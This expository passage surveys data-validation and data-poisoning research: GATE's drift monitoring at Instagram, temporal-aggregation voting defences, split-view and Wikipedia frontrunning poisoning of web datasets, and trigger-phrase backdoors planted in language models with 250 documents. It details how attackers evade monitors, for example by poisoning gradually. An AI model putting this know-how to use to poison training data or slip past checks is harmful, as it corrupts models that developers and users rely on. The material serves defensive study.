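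### Weekdays, weekends and holidays

Many false alarms come from changes that recur every week. Suppose the payment company starts retraining daily. Restaurants receive 20% of payments on weekdays and 50% on weekends, so the average over a week is about 29%. The table shows what happens if the company raises an alarm whenever the restaurant share differs from the reference by more than 10 percentage points.

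| New day | Share | Reference: previous day | Reference: average of last seven days | Reference: most similar past day | Reference: same weekday last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Saturday | 50% | False alarm | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| Normal Monday | 20% | False alarm | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Monday when a bug mislabels some merchants | 35% | Alarm | Missed | Alarm | Alarm |
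| Monday when a bug delivers Sunday's records again | 50% | Missed | Alarm | Missed | Alarm |
| Monday that is a public holiday | 50% | Passes | False alarm | Passes | False alarm |

No actual day matches the weekly average, so comparing new data with it raises false alarms on normal weekends and misses a faulty Monday that is unlike any earlier day. Comparing with the same weekday works better, except on holidays. The share is identical in the last two rows, so it cannot be used to distinguish the bug from the holiday. The company would need a calendar or another statistic, such as a count of duplicate records.

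This pattern was missing from the 30 simulated days on which Singh measured false alarms. Each day was a random sample of the same records, so the false-alarm rates may well be higher on real data.

Shankar and colleagues call their solution partition summarization. For each day, the company stores a summary, a list of statistics about that day's data. It then compares each new day with every stored summary separately, so it compares a Monday with earlier Mondays as well as with the Sunday before.

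### Finding the most similar past batches

Shankar and colleagues took this idea from a method developed in Berlin. In *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data* (2020), Redyuk, Markl and Schelter set out to find errors in changing data without experts' rules or labelled examples. The full method, which they published with Zoi Kaoudi in 2021, describes each column of a batch with seven statistics: completeness, the approximate number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It joins the statistics for all columns into one list, finds the past batches with the closest lists, and flags the new batch if even those lists are far from its own.

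At Meta this produced too many false alarms. Shankar and colleagues blame how the method puts its statistics on a common scale. In their example, the mean of one input stays at 1,993 while the mean of another falls from 284,448 to 300. If the method rescales each day's list so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, the unchanged 1,993 turns into about 0.007 on the first day and 1 on the second. An engineer would look for the fault in the wrong input. With thousands of inputs, at least one has an extreme value almost every day.

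### GATE

The method that Shankar and colleagues developed, GATE, rescales each statistic over time instead. It also takes account of inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as whether a user watched a video for one second, for two seconds or for five. It works as follows:

1. From about a month of summaries, GATE works out which inputs have statistics that rise and fall together, and puts each input into exactly one group.
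2. For each input it computes completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day. This distance is the area between the two curves whose largest gap is the KS statistic.
3. It expresses each statistic as a z-score, z = (today's value − mean of the last seven days) / standard deviation of the last seven days. It ignores the sign and averages the scores within each group.
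4. It compares the resulting list of six numbers per group with the lists of past days, leaving out days that engineers know to be corrupted. If the average distance to the most similar days is unusually large, it raises an alarm.

The z-scores prevent false alarms about numbers that always grow, such as a user's total views. Suppose a total rises by one unit every day. The mean of the last seven days is then four units below today's value and their standard deviation is two units, so z is 2 every day and today does not look unusual.

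Grouping reduces false alarms because 100 related inputs no longer count as 100 separate pieces of evidence. But it can also hide a fault. If one of the 100 inputs breaks and has a z-score of 15, while the others average 0.8, which is about what chance produces, the group's average rises only to 0.94. Shankar and colleagues write that a bug typically breaks a single input, so GATE will miss many bugs of this kind. Missing such a bug does little harm if the model can get the same information from the other 99 inputs.

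Ignoring the sign also loses information. In the restaurant example, a normal weekday is 0.63 standard deviations below the weekly mean, and the Monday with mislabelled merchants is 0.47 above it. Without the signs, the two days look similar on this statistic, so GATE has to rely on the other five to tell them apart.

### Results at Instagram

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram models that predict whether a user will click on recommended content. Each model had about a month of daily batches from the summer of 2022, with at least 20,000 inputs. They counted a day as corrupted if the model's prediction errors rose, if its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often users clicked, or if clicks fell well below their weekly average. They repeated the test with three levels of severity.

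The paper compares GATE and the method of Redyuk and colleagues with three simpler checks. One looked for drops in completeness, one for unusual z-scores, and one tested the Wasserstein distance for each input separately. At 90% recall, the best method's precision was on average 2.9 times that of Redyuk's method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. The paper reports the mean of these, a 2.1-fold gain.

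On the first dataset, GATE was about twice as precise as every other method at two of the three levels, and the Wasserstein test equalled it at the third. The simpler checks also compared each day with the previous seven, so better scaling over time can't fully explain GATE's advantage, and grouping probably helped too. GATE took about five seconds to check a day's data, or 50 seconds with the grouping step, whereas the Wasserstein test was too slow for more than about 10,000 inputs.

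These gains are based on few corrupted days. In the first dataset, 17% to 33% of days were corrupted, or roughly five to ten days. With five corrupted days, a check has to catch all of them to reach 90% recall, so one difficult day can determine its score. In the second dataset, a check that raised an alarm every day would have had a precision of 44% to 59%, because that share of days was corrupted. This leaves less room for improvement. Redyuk's method had the highest average precision on this dataset, a measure that covers all alarm thresholds, and GATE's score was about 10% lower.

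A month also contains only four or five Mondays and usually no Christmas, so a team would need more than a year of summaries to recognise a yearly event. Shankar and colleagues found that GATE needed at least a week of history before its alarms were meaningful, and they suggest using simple thresholds until then.

Engineers also used GATE to find out why one model's performance had dropped, after several days without an explanation. The model had more than 10,000 inputs, and most of them had at least one abnormal statistic. Many of the inputs in the group that GATE ranked as most abnormal had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

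### Choosing a false-alarm rate for each column

A group at Microsoft also used past batches, but set limits for each column separately. With the method of Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, a team first chooses how many false alarms it will accept. If a statistic has mean μ and standard deviation σ over past batches, Chebyshev's inequality states that

probability of a value at least β away from μ ≤ (σ / β)².

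Suppose an input's completeness has averaged 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% give a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it is very conservative. To guarantee a rate of 0.01%, the limits would have to be 100 standard deviations from the mean, so even an entirely empty column would pass.

For averages and shares, Tu and colleagues therefore assume a normal distribution, which puts the limits only 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, at about 86% and 94%. The assumption is reasonable when days differ by chance, but a holiday can break it. When a statistic has a weekly cycle, the method uses its change from seven days earlier. The method then selects the tests that catch the most artificial errors, such as missing values or changed units, while keeping the sum of their false-alarm rates within the chosen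 limit.

Tu and colleagues followed 2,000 columns at Microsoft over 60 successive batches. To test recall, they replaced a column's next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in the company. Their method had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20, including the nearest-neighbour approach of Redyuk and colleagues. Google's and Amazon's tools raised few false alarms but missed many of the replaced columns.

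Even so, at 0.01% per column, a model with 20,000 inputs could produce two false alarms a day. The method also assumes that the past batches are clean. Tu and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand, but that doesn't cover a pipeline that has been running for years.

### GATE on other data

An independent test of GATE gave much worse results. In *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework*, Dong, Palpanas and Sahri (2025) made 50 clean and 50 faulty batches from each of several public tables, so a check that flagged every batch would be right half the time. On credit-card applications, GATE flagged nearly every clean batch and was right 51% of the time. On hotel bookings, it was right 98% of the time for typing errors and missing values, but missed every batch with out-of-range numbers. Redyuk's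 method was right about 96% of the time for these kinds of error on both tables. On Airbnb listings and bicycle trips, which contained real errors, both methods flagged every batch.

The batches were random samples without dates, so GATE had no weekly pattern to learn. Dong and colleagues also presented their own method, which classified all of these batches correctly. Their results don't contradict the Instagram study, but a team with a different kind of data can't expect the same precision from GATE. The open-source version, *GATE*, now also checks embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent things such as texts and images.

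### Storing summaries instead of records

Summaries take up little space. Six statistics for each of 20,000 inputs are 120,000 numbers, or about one megabyte a day. Storing 99 percentiles of every input, so that the company can compare whole distributions later, adds about 16 megabytes a day. The records themselves take up several petabytes a day at Meta. Shankar and colleagues note that past data can also be off limits for privacy reasons. A company may still be able to keep averages in that case, but statistics such as the maximum can reveal one person's payment.

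Stored summaries can also help a team find out when a problem began. If the payment company discovers in week 12 that its model is behaving oddly, it can check the earlier summaries and may find that one group of inputs changed in week 1.

But the company cannot retrain a model from summaries. Suppose a stored summary gives an average payment of 40 euros and a fraud rate of 3%. The frauds could have been the largest payments or the smallest, and a fraud model has to learn which. More statistics would narrow the possibilities but would not recover the individual records. If the company kept only summaries, it would know that week 0 was clean but have no records from that week to train on.

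### Bugs and attackers

GATE's designers had engineering bugs in mind, and several of their choices would help an attacker. They count a batch as corrupted only if it lowers the model's measured performance. A backdoor may not lower it, so an alarm about a batch that plants one would count as false. A few dozen poisoned records with ordinary values hardly change a day's averages, and grouping dilutes the change further.

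An attacker can also poison the data gradually. A statistic that rises by the same small amount every day settles at a z-score of about 2, whether the cause is legitimate growth or poisoning. Poisoned days that go unnoticed also become reference data. If GATE has 30 past days, it might compare each new day with the closest tenth of them, which is three days. Once three of the past days are poisoned, a fourth day like them has three close matches and looks normal.

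Finer summaries would make small changes easier to see. Bylois, Neven and Vansummeren (2024), in *Data Ingestion Validation Through Stable Conditional Metrics with Ranking and Filtering*, argue that statistics for a whole batch miss errors confined to part of it. They use past batches to learn tests for parts of the data, and these tests did better on two datasets with seven kinds of error. The payment company could, for instance, track each merchant's fraud rate. In the earlier example, 50 poisoned payments cut an electronics shop's fraud rate from 20% to 10%.

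However, with only 50 payments in a normal week, chance moves the shop's rate by about six percentage points in either direction. A single week at 10% would not stand out among thousands of merchants, but several in a row would, as long as the company still had the shop's figures from before the attack.

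## Using the age of data to limit what an attacker can change (2023)

Figures from before an attack, and the records behind them, make a good standard of comparison because the attacker had no chance to change them. A gang that starts in June can send the payment company as many misleading payments as it can afford from then on, but it cannot make a payment in the previous March. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) bases a defence on this limit.

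Earlier guarantees, such as the bound from Steinhardt and colleagues, depend on how many poisoned records the attacker can supply. Wang and Feizi object that attackers can often supply more than the defender expects, as spammers do when they buy accounts in bulk. Wang and Feizi therefore limit the attacker's time and allow any number of poisoned records.

### Earliness and duration

Suppose the payment company now retrains once a month. Number the months in order, and let T be the newest month in the training data. Two numbers then describe an attack:

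earliness = T − month of the first poisoned record + 1

duration = month of the last poisoned record − month of the first + 1.

If a gang plants records from March to May and the company trains on data up to December, the attack has an earliness of 10 months and a duration of 3. A month later, the earliness is 11 and the duration is still 3. While an attack is going on, the two numbers are equal, and if the company discovers it then, they also equal the detection delay in whole months.

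The defence assumes that an attacker who begins in June, for example, can add, change or remove any record dated June or later, but cannot change or remove earlier records or backdate new ones. How safe this assumption is depends on who sets the dates.

### Dates that an attacker can choose

The author of a web page chooses the date it shows. Edublogs, a blog host, explains to its users how to backdate posts after a holiday. According to WPBeginner's *how to back date your wordpress posts*, a post moved from July to January then appears in the January archive. If a company sorted web pages by these dates, an attacker could choose which month a page was sorted into. The dates that web servers report are no more reliable. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) notes that many servers are deliberately set to report recent dates so that search engines keep coming back.

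The dates on programs can also be unreliable. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the date written inside each of 2.9 million Windows programs with the date it was first received by VirusTotal, a service that collects and scans suspicious files. The median gap was 203.5 days for harmless files and 3,157 days, more than eight and a half years, for malware. Attackers create some of these gaps deliberately. They cite POSHSPY, malware that gave the programs it downloaded dates before 2013 to exploit defences that trust old files.

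But a false date is weak evidence of an attack. In the collection's training set, 24% of harmless programs and 45% of malicious ones had a plainly suspicious date, such as zero, a date after the file had first appeared, or a time shared to the second by at least 1,000 files. Some honest developers replace the date with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces an identical file.

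Git, the most common system for recording changes to software, lets users set dates and rewrite history. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, searched about 54 million recorded changes, most of them from Git. Almost 50,000 had dates before November 1990, when an early forerunner of Git came out, and more than 80,000 were dated earlier than a change they built on. Conversion tools caused many of these errors. The search could find only impossible dates, so it would miss a plausible date faked by an attacker.

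A defence that relies on dates can do worse than one that ignores them if the dates are false. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a search step that favours newer documents when choosing what a language model will consult. When the dates were correct, this step lowered the rate of outdated documents misleading the model by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were incorrect, it never picked the up-to-date document, although ordinary search sometimes did.

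The collector should therefore use the date on which a record arrived. *iCrawl* (2016) describes how search engines and web archives similarly date a page by when their crawler, the program that downloads pages, first discovered it. An arrival date may be late. Raff and Kapoor cite an older comparison which found that other security companies could see a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. A late date doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only puts the record among newer data.

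A team has to record arrival dates from the start, because they are hard to reconstruct later. Raff and Kapoor trained several kinds of model to infer the dates from the files. On their hardest test, the best model put only 58% of pairs of files in the right order, where guessing would get 50%.

Each arrival date has to apply to a page's text, so that an edited page becomes a new record. If a crawler instead records only when it first saw the address, a page from 2015 that somebody rewrote yesterday still counts as old. When the text is dated, even an attacker who times an edit to the moment an archive copies the page can poison only that month's batch.

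Fraud labels are harder to handle because they can arrive up to three months after the payment. Suppose the gang takes over some customer accounts in June and falsely disputes payments made in April. The April payments still have correct dates, but their labels have changed. To keep the assumption true, the company would have to put each payment in the batch for the month when its label became final. Its newest model would then be trained on few payments from the last three months.

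An intruder who can write to the company's storage can insert records under any date. A separate record kept by someone else makes this easier to detect. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) uses an independent archive of events on the code-hosting site GitHub to find out whether a change missing from a large mirror of public software was never collected or disappeared when someone rewrote the history. The payment company could store a short digital fingerprint of each month's batch with an outside firm and recompute it later. A mismatch would show that the batch had changed, though not how.

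### One vote for each month

Wang and Feizi call their defence temporal aggregation. Its basic version works as follows:

1. At the end of each month, train a new model on that month's records alone, and keep it.
2. When a payment comes in, ask each of the latest k monthly models for a label.
3. Return the label with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed rule.

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues took a vote among models trained on different time slices, but only to clean the training data. In the 2023 method, the vote is the final decision.

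The more direct ancestor is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). It assigns each training record to one of k groups by hashing the record's content, and trains one model on each group. Each record is in only one group, so a poisoned record can change at most one model's vote, as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) explains. This narrows the gap between two labels by at most two votes, because one label loses a vote and the other gains it.

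If 24 such models vote 20 to 4, adding any seven records cannot change the result. But an attacker who adds 50 records would affect about 21 of the 24 groups by chance alone, and could choose records that affect all of them. If the records are grouped by month instead, an attacker who adds records in a single month affects only one model, whether they add 50 records or 50,000.

Now suppose the monthly models choose label c for some payment, and consider every attack with an earliness of at most τ months. The earliness theorem states that none of these attacks can change the result if, for every other label c′,

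votes for c among models older than the newest τ > votes for c′ among the same models + τ.

If the tie rule prefers c to c′, equality is enough. The proof is by counting votes. The attacker cannot change data from before the attack, so at most the newest τ models differ from what they would otherwise have been. In the worst case, all τ vote for the same rival label, while the older models vote as before. If c still wins in that case, the attacker cannot change the result.

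For example, 24 monthly models might vote 20 to 4 for "fraud", with the four "legitimate" votes coming from among the oldest models. An attack that began seven months ago could affect only the seven newest models. The other 17 vote 13 to 4 for "fraud", so even if all seven poisoned models vote "legitimate", "fraud" still wins 13 to 11. An attack that began eight months ago could produce a 12 to 12 tie. The decision is therefore safe from any attack that began in the last seven months, or eight if the tie rule favours "fraud".

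The company can use the same count to check whether an attack changed the result of a vote. If it sees a vote of 20 to 4 and learns that an attack began seven months ago, it knows the winner would have been the same without the attack.

The duration theorem covers attacks that ended some time ago. An attack that lasted d months reaches at most d consecutive monthly models, but they can be anywhere among the k. The result is safe if, for every possible run of d consecutive models and every rival label c′,

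votes for c outside the run > votes for c′ outside the run + d.

The proof is the same, except that the company has to check each position of the run. The table shows how the guarantees for a vote of 20 to 4 depend on which models disagree, counting a tie as a loss.

| Position of the four dissenting models | Safe from attacks begun within | Safe from attacks lasting up to |
|---|---|---|
| The four oldest | 7 months | 7 months |
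| The four newest | 11 months | 7 months |
| Every sixth model | 8 months | 8 months |

When the newest four models already vote against the winner, an attacker gains nothing by poisoning them, so a recent attack must last longer to change the result. An attack that ended earlier could still reach eight consecutive models that vote for the winner.

The guaranteed duration is never longer than the guaranteed earliness, because an attack that began τ months ago cannot have lasted longer than τ months. Even if all 24 models agree, neither guarantee exceeds 11 months, or 12 with a favourable tie rule, so a company that wants a longer guarantee has to let older models vote.

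Voting defences also protect against backdoors if the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data, a condition given in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If a delivery note with an odd phrase fools only the poisoned models, the others outvote them. But the Windows malware of Yang and colleagues also got past clean classifiers, so a vote would probably not have stopped it.

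### The test on news headlines

To test the method, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months. The task was to put each headline in one of 41 categories, such as Travel or World News. They simulated continuous collection, with a new version of the classifier every month.

For a sizable share of the test headlines, attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, provably could not change the result of the vote. This holds even if the attacker wrote most of the headlines in those months. None of the filters that Koh and colleagues broke with 3% poisoned data offers a comparable guarantee.

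However, a sizable share is not all, and an attacker can choose what to target. If the models already disagree about a headline, a short attack may be enough to change the result. The payment company would have the same problem with borderline payments, which are also the ones a gang would most want approved.

Each model had little to learn from because the average month had only about 2,700 headlines, or 66 per category. HuffPost dated its own headlines, so the experiment did not test how the defence performs when outsiders supply the dates.

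### What older data costs

Each model can learn from several months of data instead of one. When Wang and Feizi trained on 12 months of headlines, accuracy on World News fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, while accuracy on Travel rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. Last year's travel headlines still resemble this year's, so more of them help. World news changes with who is in office and where there is a war. An editor may also move a subject to another category, which makes the old labels wrong.

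Longer training periods also weaken one of the guarantees. If each model trains on n months of data and a new model still appears every month, a single poisoned month is in the training data of n models, and an attack lasting d months can affect up to d + n − 1 models. With n = 12, one poisoned month can affect 12 of the 24 models, which is enough to overturn a vote of 20 to 4. The earliness guarantee does not change, because a model that finished training before the attack has no poisoned data from it, however far back its training data goes.

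Old data has similar costs and benefits for language models. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with three billion parameters on 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. Some models saw only the newest release at each step, while others also replayed older data, and one version gave every release so far an equal share.

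They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On material from about the same time as the newest training data, equal replay changed perplexity as follows:

| Test material | Change in perplexity with equal replay |
|---|---|
| Answers about mathematics | 5% lower |
| Documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995 | 3% lower |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers | 4% higher |
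| Documentation for PyTorch, a software library from 2016 | 13% higher |

Much of the older data predates PyTorch, so a model cannot learn about PyTorch from it. Li and colleagues found a better compromise by using the newest release for half of the training at each step. The increase for PyTorch was then between 3% and 4%, and the models still forgot much less of the older web than models trained without replay.

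Replay alone does not limit an attacker the way voting among models does, because it trains one model on both old and new data, so a poisoned new month affects that model directly. But the results suggest that no single age limit suits every subject. A news site could let models from the past two years vote on Travel and rely on recent ones for World News, where it would have to accept a shorter guarantee.

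The vote also delays legitimate changes, because the theorem that protects the company from a seven-month attack applies equally to seven months of data on real fraud. Suppose thieves start to favour late-night purchases of gift cards, which all 24 models classify as harmless. Even if each new monthly model learns the pattern at once, it takes more than a year for 13 of them to replace older models and change the vote.

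Weekly models would adapt in 13 weeks, but a vote of 24 models would be safe for at most 11 or 12 weeks, and each model would learn from only about 300 frauds. The company could also leave decisions to a model trained on its usual window and use the vote only as an alarm. It would adapt quickly but lose the guarantee.

### Criticism and other guarantees

A common objection to voting defences is that they need too much computation and data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that they can require thousands of models, all of which must be run on every query, and thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs. With 24 monthly models the numbers are much smaller, but every payment still takes 24 predictions, and each model is trained on a small part of the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*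 (2026) argues that defences of this type do not apply to general training settings, and proposes a way to compute exact guarantees for unmodified training.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider Wang and Feizi's work the closest to their own but criticise it for assuming that the attacker poisons stored datasets all at once. A real attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust the next batch of poison.

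This makes little difference to the earliness theorem. The proof already assumes that every model since the start of the attack votes in the worst possible way, so an attacker who reacts cleverly can't do more damage than that. It matters more for the duration theorem. Suppose the gang poisons the data from March to May and then stops, but the poisoned vote wrongly blocks a group of honest customers, who then leave. The June data contains no poison, yet it differs from what it would have been without the attack, and so does the June model. The same happens if a team fine-tunes each month's model from the previous one, or uses the current model to filter the next training data, as the network monitors of 2008 did.

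Bose and colleagues give a guaranteed limit on the damage that an attacker who reacts to a model's updates can do on average in the long run. In their framework, the model updates after each new record, and each record is poisoned with probability ε. The attacker sees every update and may send any value within a permitted range.

Suppose the payment company keeps a running estimate of the average payment. Each new payment z changes the old estimate θ to

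new θ = (1 − η) × θ + η × z,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If honest payments average 40 euros, 2% of records are poisoned and the largest permitted payment is 1,000 euros, an attacker who always sends the maximum moves the estimate to an average of 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 59.20 euros. The attacker can keep this up for years without moving the average any further.

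This guarantee requires a limit on the attacker's share of the data but no limit on time, so it suits a company that can cap how much each user contributes. So far, Bose and colleagues can compute it only for estimates of an average and for simple linear classifiers. Temporal aggregation works with any type of model, as long as the dates are correct and training on the same data always gives the same result.

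*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) limits both the number of periods an attacker can poison, K, and the amount of poison in each, M. K is sometimes a better measure than duration. For example, an attack that poisons only January and December lasts 12 months, but its K is 2. If each model is trained on one month of data, that attack can change only two votes. A vote of 20 to 4 is safe from any seven poisoned months, whether or not they are consecutive.

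That theory is about a learner that no longer has the data from earlier periods. Temporal aggregation can also work without that data because, like the voting method from 2008, it relies on the models already trained on it.

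## Poisoning of web data and language models (2023–2026)

The payment company logs its own records, so it can date each one on arrival and keep a copy. Developers of image and language models instead take most of their training data from websites that other people own and can change at any time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker with little money could get chosen content into public datasets built from such websites. In 2025, other researchers found that a language model can learn a backdoor from a few hundred documents, and in 2026 activists began planting bad data openly.

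### Web addresses whose content changes

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images. A team that wants to train on the dataset downloads every image from its original site, often years after the maintainers collected the addresses. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy them. A new owner can put a different image at the old address, and every later download will pair it with the original caption. The paper calls this split-view poisoning.

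Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in 2022 and counted the images on expired ones. They also estimated how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images within reach for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
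| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older lists tend to be more exposed to poisoning, but new ones are vulnerable too. Collecting the COYO-700M list took almost a year, so on the day it came out, someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

An attacker could control 0.01% of a dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, for $60 a year or less. Far fewer images can do harm. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label the attacker wanted.

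They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M belonged to a domain dealer who had replaced the images with advertisements.

Their remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The maintainers compute the hashes when they first collect the images. The download program computes them again and discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

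Rejecting images whose hashes have changed also discards many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. Many websites resize or recompress their pictures, so a team that checked hashes would have lost 62% of the images it could still download. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

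Hashes also help only if someone checks them. PubFig and a similar dataset already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets published image hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the program used for about three quarters of the downloads.

A matching hash shows that an image is the one the maintainers collected, but not that it was clean when they collected it. If the hash doesn't match, the team knows that the image has changed, but can recover the original only if somebody kept a snapshot of the files themselves.

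### Edits timed to a snapshot

Snapshots can themselves be poisoned if an attacker can predict when they will be taken. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on the official snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is online when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

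The English snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach an article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

If the last snapshot reached an article 14 hours after it started, the next one will probably take about as long to reach it. Most predictions made this way were correct to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues combined them with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could get poisoned text into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

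These figures are estimates from past data, because the researchers made no edits themselves. They expect that limits on rapid editing and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below these estimates. But an attacker who wants to change what a model learns about one company needs to edit only a few articles.

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker has to keep a bad edit online for the whole snapshot. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so random order protects about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of the articles in a 24-hour snapshot. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to repeat an edit after someone undoes it.

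Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot until it has been corrected. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators would be allowed to make changes during that day, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text.

Holding a snapshot back works only if the wait is longer than the time it takes to detect bad edits. Articles that few people read may stay wrong for months, and editors may never notice a change that looks reasonable to a human reader. The problem is harder for Common Crawl because nobody reviews edits to the web as a whole.

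### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models seemed safer under this assumption because an attacker would need to supply an enormous amount of text. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much.

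The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse, and the increase was above 200 at all four sizes. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

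The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The model with 13 billion parameters learned from 260 billion tokens in all, and the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%, about 22 times as much, with a similar effect.

Tests on whole distributions can't realistically detect such a share. If the documents in the largest training set average 1,000 tokens, the set contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. Poisoning that share of the documents can't change the frequency of any property by more than about one in a million, so it adds at most 0.000001 to a KS statistic. Even with a reference set of the same size, the threshold for an alarm is 0.00012, more than 100 times as high. People reading documents at random would have to read about three million for a 95%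 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Checking individual documents is more likely to work, because long runs of random tokens are easy to recognise. Searching for new phrases could also work, since all 250 documents contain the same trigger, but the defender doesn't know which phrase to look for among the thousands of new product names and slogans in every new crawl.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They made a partly trained model switch from English to German after a trigger, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 when fine-tuning Llama made little difference.

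In the experiment with 250 documents, the models learned to write gibberish after a phrase that users would hardly ever type, and did not learn a false belief or a hidden goal. News reports have sometimes stated this result too broadly. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, writes that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether such text would get past a developer's filters. They also did not put these models through post-training, the later stages that turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant. When they trained the model with the German backdoor on more clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

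### From a web page into the training data

Two studies from 2026 examined these open questions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much of what an attacker writes in the comment sections of other people's websites would reach a model. They simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and followed the planted comments through three steps:

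1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. When a standard program extracted the text of such a page, it kept the planted comment in 71.9% of cases.
3. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed the filters of Dolma 3, a public training dataset. These filters look for odd formatting, text in other languages and low quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to comment on about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting.

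The filters removed most of the pages, but the poison was not the cause, since only 7.2% of the pages passed even with their original comments in place. Filters of this kind select readable English text, which includes well-written false comments.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It counts every comment section as open, although moderators may delete the planted comments. These comments also averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them might not be enough for a backdoor.

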